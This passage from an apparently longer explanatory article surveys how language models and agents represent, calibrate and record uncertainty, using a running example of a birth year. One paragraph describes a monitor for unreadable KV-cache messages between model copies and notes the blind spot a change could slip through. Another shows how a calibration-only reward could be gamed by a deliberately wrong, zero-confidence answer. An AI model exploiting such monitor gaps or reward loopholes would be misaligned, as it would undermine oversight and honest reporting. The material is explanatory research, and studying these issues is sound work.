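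Small models trained from scratch on the puzzles behaved differently. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with the hidden steps and 13.8% without them. Its states gave weight both to the correct next category and to wrong ones it could have tried, which is good evidence that a continuous state can carry several options forward. But the options were branches of a search with a definite answer, and the model had a vocabulary of only 40 tokens, so the result may not extend to a large model's uncertainty about facts.

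### Is the doubt in these states calibrated?

The results from Zhang, Wu, Zheng, Koriagin and their colleagues cover accuracy and length, and higher accuracy doesn't show whether a method preserves uncertainty. A direct test would use many questions like Halme's birth year. It would compare the answer probabilities after one run of soft reasoning with how often each answer appears over many ordinary runs, then check both against the facts. If the soft run gave 1961 a probability close to 40%, it would have preserved the uncertainty, while 98% would mean it had the same problem as ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

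Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied calibration in hidden-state reasoning in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*. They trained a separate small model to read the states of CODI, a system that learns hidden reasoning from written reasoning. For a CODI version of GPT-2, the small model picked the system's eventual answer from four candidates 76% of the time, compared with 36% when it couldn't see the states. It also predicted whether the system would be right if it stopped reasoning and answered immediately, with an AUROC of 0.83.

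The reader can also return a set of possible answers instead of one. Wang and colleagues used held-out questions to set a threshold so that the set should include the system's eventual answer at least 90% of the time. The sets contained 1.49 of the four candidates on average. The guarantee holds only for new questions similar to the held-out ones, and it covers only the system's eventual answer, which may be false.

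*Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) found less encouraging evidence in Coconut, where the states behind right and wrong answers differed very little. Both findings can be true because, as Wang and colleagues point out, being able to predict which problems a system will get right doesn't mean being able to rank attempts at the same problem. A predictor could do well on the first task just by recognising hard questions.

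*NoisyCoconut* (2026) adds noise to the hidden states so that the reasoning branches into different paths, then uses those paths to assess confidence in the output. Like ordinary repeated sampling, this measures uncertainty by comparing paths instead of reading it from a single path.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models don't have to write from left to right. A common type starts with a row of blanks, called masks, and fills in some of them at each step. It can leave Halme's birth year blank while it fills in the parts of her biography it predicts with more confidence. Some versions can also turn a word back into a blank and fill it again, so an early "1961" doesn't have to determine everything written later.

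A mask shows that the model hasn't chosen a word yet, but not that 1961 has a probability of 0.40. Filling several masks at once can also produce contradictions. If the model draws the birth year and her age in 1985 independently in the same step, they will disagree 65.5% of the time, unless a later step corrects one of them. Once every mask is filled, the biography contains a plain "1961" like any other, with nothing to mark it as a guess.

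### The answer is still made of words

Soft tokens and Coconut states exist only inside the model. When the reasoning ends, the software has to pick tokens for the answer. A user or another model that reads the answer can't see the probabilities behind those tokens, so the model can convey its doubt only in words or numbers.

Two models can avoid text if one sends the other its KV cache. The receiver could then, in principle, use the sender's states from before the year. The receiver has to be the same model or have a way to convert the cache, and people can't read what the models exchange. Wang and colleagues tested a partial safeguard on artificial messages between copies of Qwen3 4B. Their reader extracted facts from the cache and compared them with the sender's public statement. It caught 93.1% of swapped messages at a target false-alarm rate of 5%. But the reader works from a compressed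 version of the cache, so it would miss a change confined to the part that the compression removes.

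## Can a model write its doubt down for later turns?

An assistant could answer, "Halme was born in 1961, but I'm only 40% sure, and 1962 is almost as likely." Unlike a soft token, this sentence stays in the transcript, where a user, another model or the same model can read it later. The stated confidence helps only if it is roughly accurate and the reader acts on it. Developers can train or prompt a model to state its confidence more accurately, but a later reader may still ignore it.

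### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning often rewards a model only for being right, however confident the answer sounds. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence, q, between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and subtract a penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the Brier score for a single answer. Suppose the model answers 1961, which has a 40% chance of being right:

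| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.20 |

If p is the true chance of being right and q is the stated confidence, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so honest confidence gets the best average score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The p² term also favours the most likely answer, since answering 1962 with an honest confidence of 0.35 would get an average reward of only 0.12.

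If a model were rewarded only for calibration, it could avoid any penalty by saying that Halme was born in 1700 and stating a confidence of zero. Under the combined reward, that answer scores 0, which is less than the 0.16 for an honest guess. With some other proper scoring rules, the combined reward would still favor the deliberately wrong answer. For example, if a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier score, an honest guess of 1961 would score −0.27 on average, while the wrong answer would still score 0.

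Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. Training with the new reward gave almost the same accuracy as training on correctness alone (62.1% and 63.0%), but calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21 instead of 0.46, which is still too high for a reader to trust a stated "40%" on unfamiliar material. When the model trained only on correctness was prompted to analyse its uncertainty, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the new reward.

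The researchers also used the stated confidence to weight votes among repeated answers. If two samples give 1961 with a confidence of 0.4 each and one gives 1962 with 0.9, 1962 wins by 0.9 to 0.8. Weighted voting was more accurate on average than ordinary majority voting. But software counted the votes, and the experiment didn't test whether a model reading the scores in a later turn would use them.

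### A score at the end or a marker along the way

A score at the end of an answer comes too late to change the reasoning behind it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, compared such a score with a marker that the model writes during its reasoning when it reaches a doubtful point. For the score, they used the same reward as Damani and colleagues in a different algebraic form. For the marker, they used four basic rewards:

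| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 5 | −2 |
| Marker | 3.5 | 0 |

If p is the chance of being right, the average reward is 5p − 2(1 − p) without a marker and 3.5p with one. The marker therefore raises the average reward whenever p is below about 57%. For Halme's birth year, the average rises from 0.8 to 1.4.

Both kinds of training made the model's doubts more visible. After training with the score, the share of wrong answers to factual questions with a stated confidence above 0.5 fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. Training with the marker had less consistent results. On one development set, a system based on the marker sent 88.2% of wrong answers to a search step, up from 15.1% before training. Across six sets of factual questions, 58.7% of wrong answers contained a marker, up from 38.0%.

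Guo and colleagues then had the software search for evidence when the model signalled doubt, and had the model answer again. When the score triggered the searches, the model answered 41.6% of 2,500 questions correctly, and the software searched on 48% of them. When the marker triggered the searches, the model answered 40.9% correctly, and the software searched on 61%. A system that always searched answered 28.4% correctly, and one that never searched answered 25.9% correctly.

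Some of the gain probably came from training improving the answers themselves, not just from better-timed searches. On the Natural Questions dataset, the system with the trained score searched only 25% of the time but got 23 percentage points more right than the system that never searched. If searching were the only cause, nearly every search would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

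In this experiment the recorded doubt affected what happened next through a fixed rule in the software, so the results don't show whether the model would become more careful just from reading its own marker. Guo and colleagues tested only factual questions, and they note that agents working over many turns may need several kinds of marker.

### Prompting for better hedges

Developers who can't train a model can still change its instructions. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write instructions for other models. The most effective kind describes the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. The researchers didn't tailor the instructions to each subject or retrain the models.

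The faithfulness score cMFG gives each confidence band equal weight. The instructions raised a model's average cMFG across ten sets of questions by up to 0.30 compared with no request for hedging, and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request to hedge. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons.

The description of self-awareness accounts for only part of the increase in score. On one set of questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the simple request, 0.68 to 0.69 with instructions that only gave examples of hedges, and 0.75 with the full instructions.

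Some of the gain could come from hedging more often rather than from matching hedges more closely to the model's confidence, since wording every answer as a 50-50 guess also scores 0.75. *MetaFaith* tests hedges only in the answer where they appear, not their effect on later turns.

### Carrying doubt from one step to the next

Suppose an agent guesses that Halme was born in 1961, with a 40% chance of being right, and uses the year to work out when she started school. If the second step is 90% reliable, the chance that both steps are right is

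0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

This assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that the second is equally reliable whether or not the year is right. Otherwise, the answer could be anywhere from 0.30 (if the second step fails only when the year is right) to 0.40 (if it never fails when the year is right).

The product can also greatly underestimate how likely the conclusion is to be right. If the agent only needs to know whether Halme was under 25 throughout 1985, all three candidate years give the same answer. The conclusion is then about as reliable as the second step, even if the year is wrong.

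Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, handle the dependence between steps by defining the second factor as the chance that the current step is right given that all earlier steps were right. This makes the multiplication exact. But the agent has to estimate that conditional chance, and when it states "90%", it may be estimating something else.

Two earlier methods estimate uncertainty over an agent's whole run. *SAUP* (2024) combines the uncertainty of every step, weighting each step according to the agent's situation. *UProp* (2025) samples several runs and uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two outcomes occur together than if they were independent. According to Zhang and colleagues, these methods measure the risk but don't give the agent a way to reduce it.

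A long run creates another problem for multiplied confidence. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested GPT-5.1 on simulated household tasks from a benchmark called ALFWorld. Multiplying its stated confidence over all steps separated successful runs from failures with an AUROC of 0.909, which looks excellent. But random numbers in place of the stated confidence gave 0.916, and dividing one by the number of steps gave 0.957. Failed runs were longer, and a product shrinks with every step. (The paper defines the score as a geometric mean, which would largely cancel this effect, but the reported calibration errors fit a plain product.)

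### Do agents act on their recorded doubt?

Zhang and colleagues put the agent's doubt into its transcript. At each step, the agent states its confidence and explains its concerns, and the software keeps both for later steps to read. In a separate mechanism, a low confidence makes the agent reconsider immediately. The software gives it its own explanation, samples three alternatives and favours those that are both confident and consistent with one another. The researchers tested each mechanism on 140 household tasks and 140 tasks in a simulated online shop, WebShop:

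| Method | Household tasks completed | Shopping tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Keeps its doubts in the transcript | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reconsiders when unsure, but doesn't keep its doubts | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Does both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Keeping the doubts let the ordinary agent complete only three more tasks on each benchmark. Adding them to an agent that already reconsidered let it complete two more household tasks and six more shopping tasks. Reconsidering helped more, though some of that benefit came from making several attempts. An agent that sampled six options at every step and took a majority vote completed 69.5% of the household tasks and 37.1% of the shopping tasks.

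Matsnev ran a more closely matched comparison. Both versions of the agent stated their confidence and concerns at every step, but the software deleted these notes from one version's history and kept them in the other's. Across five models and five sets of 100 tasks, average success was 28.6% without the notes and 27.8% with them. GPT-5.1 did about ten percentage points better with the notes on the standard household and shopping tasks, but slightly worse on a set of simulated websites. Each model attempted each task only once per method, so even the larger differences could be partly due to chance.

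The notes may affect what an agent says more than what it does. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, keeping notes cut the calibration error of the agent's final confidence from 0.306 to 0.109 on household tasks and from 0.335 to 0.185 on shopping tasks. Matsnev's results for GPT-5.1 imply that its average final confidence fell from about 80% to 67% on shopping tasks but barely changed on the simulated websites. An agent can therefore reflect its earlier doubts in its stated confidence, yet complete about as many tasks as before.

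Sometimes it is better to ask the user. Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two of the sets, for example by changing "a mug" to "something", and let the agent request clarification. The F1 score is high only if an agent catches most of the incomplete requests and seldom asks about complete ones. Keeping the notes raised the average F1 score of the five models from 0.39 to 0.50 on household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.21 on shopping tasks. This is some evidence that later steps use recorded doubt, although some models' scores fell.

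Matsnev then had the agent score separately how incomplete the request was, and added a rule that it must ask if this score reached 0.5. This raised F1 to 0.68 and 0.46. A low confidence score alone could mean either that the task was hard or that the user had left something out, so the separate score makes it clearer when to ask. The method introduced the score and the rule at the same time, so the results don't show which helped more.

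The clearest evidence that models respond to written hedges is Kwon's memory experiment, where adding "probably" to a stored claim made all five models approve far fewer requests. That hedge applied to a single fact that determined the decision. But an agent may note only that it has some concerns, which gives later steps less to act on.

### Keeping the alternatives and the source

A more useful note about Halme would list all the candidates: "1961 (40%), 1962 (35%), 1963 (25%); from the model's memory, no document checked." Suppose the agent later finds an article that gives 1962. Articles of this kind are right 90% of the time, and their errors are split evenly between the other two years. Bayes' rule raises the probability of 1962 to

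(0.35 × 0.90) / (0.35 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.05) = 0.91

A note that gives only "1961, 40%" isn't enough for this calculation. If 1962 had started at 5% and 1963 at 55%, the same article would raise 1962 to only 49%. ConfChat's token scores also keep rejected candidates available, but outside the transcript.

Recording the source helps prevent double counting, because an agent can then tell when several others are repeating the same guess. The agent still has to take the label into account, which one of the five models in Kwon's experiment largely failed to do.

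Stored confidence can also go out of date. Once the agent finds the article, the 40% for 1961 is wrong, and so is any confidence stored for claims based on that year, such as Halme's age when she won a competition. To update these figures, the software needs a record of which claims depend on which. If the old notes stay in the transcript, the model may read two conflicting figures in a later turn and use the wrong one.

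Checking an answer can make the stored confidence score less accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent sometimes reconsidered a doubtful plan, invented a justification for it and became much more confident, going from 0.5 to 0.9 for example, before failing. Their software stores the new score with the chosen action, so the record passed to a later step would show 0.9 beside a bad plan, with no sign of the earlier doubt.

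### The cost of writing doubt down

Confidence notes take up space and attention. In Damani and colleagues' tests, answers with an analysis of uncertainty averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the model trained only on correctness. Leaving out the analysis cut the length to 113 tokens but raised calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09. A confidence score alone may therefore be a reasonable compromise for routine answers.

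For agents, the notes may also interfere with the task. Average success fell from 27.8% with ordinary confidence notes to 27.0% with Matsnev's separate score for incomplete requests. Matsnev attributes this to the agent spending its reasoning on whether the request is clear. A difference of 0.8 percentage points is weak evidence for that, but GPT-5.1's success on the simulated websites fell much further, from 32.1% when it stated its confidence without keeping it for later turns to 19.2% with the separate score.

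The confidence figure is itself sampled. Suppose a model that has answered 1961 gives "40%" a probability of 0.6 and "70%" a probability of 0.4. If it draws "70%", the transcript contains only that figure, so the model has lost information about its confidence just as it lost the other birth years.

Damani and colleagues measured this variation by having their trained model analyse the same answer several times. Its stated confidence usually changed little, and averaging the figures improved the Brier score only modestly. For that model, sampling a single figure seems to lose little information on most questions. But a consistent figure can still be wrong, and on unfamiliar questions the model often gave competing answers confidence levels that added up to more than 100%.
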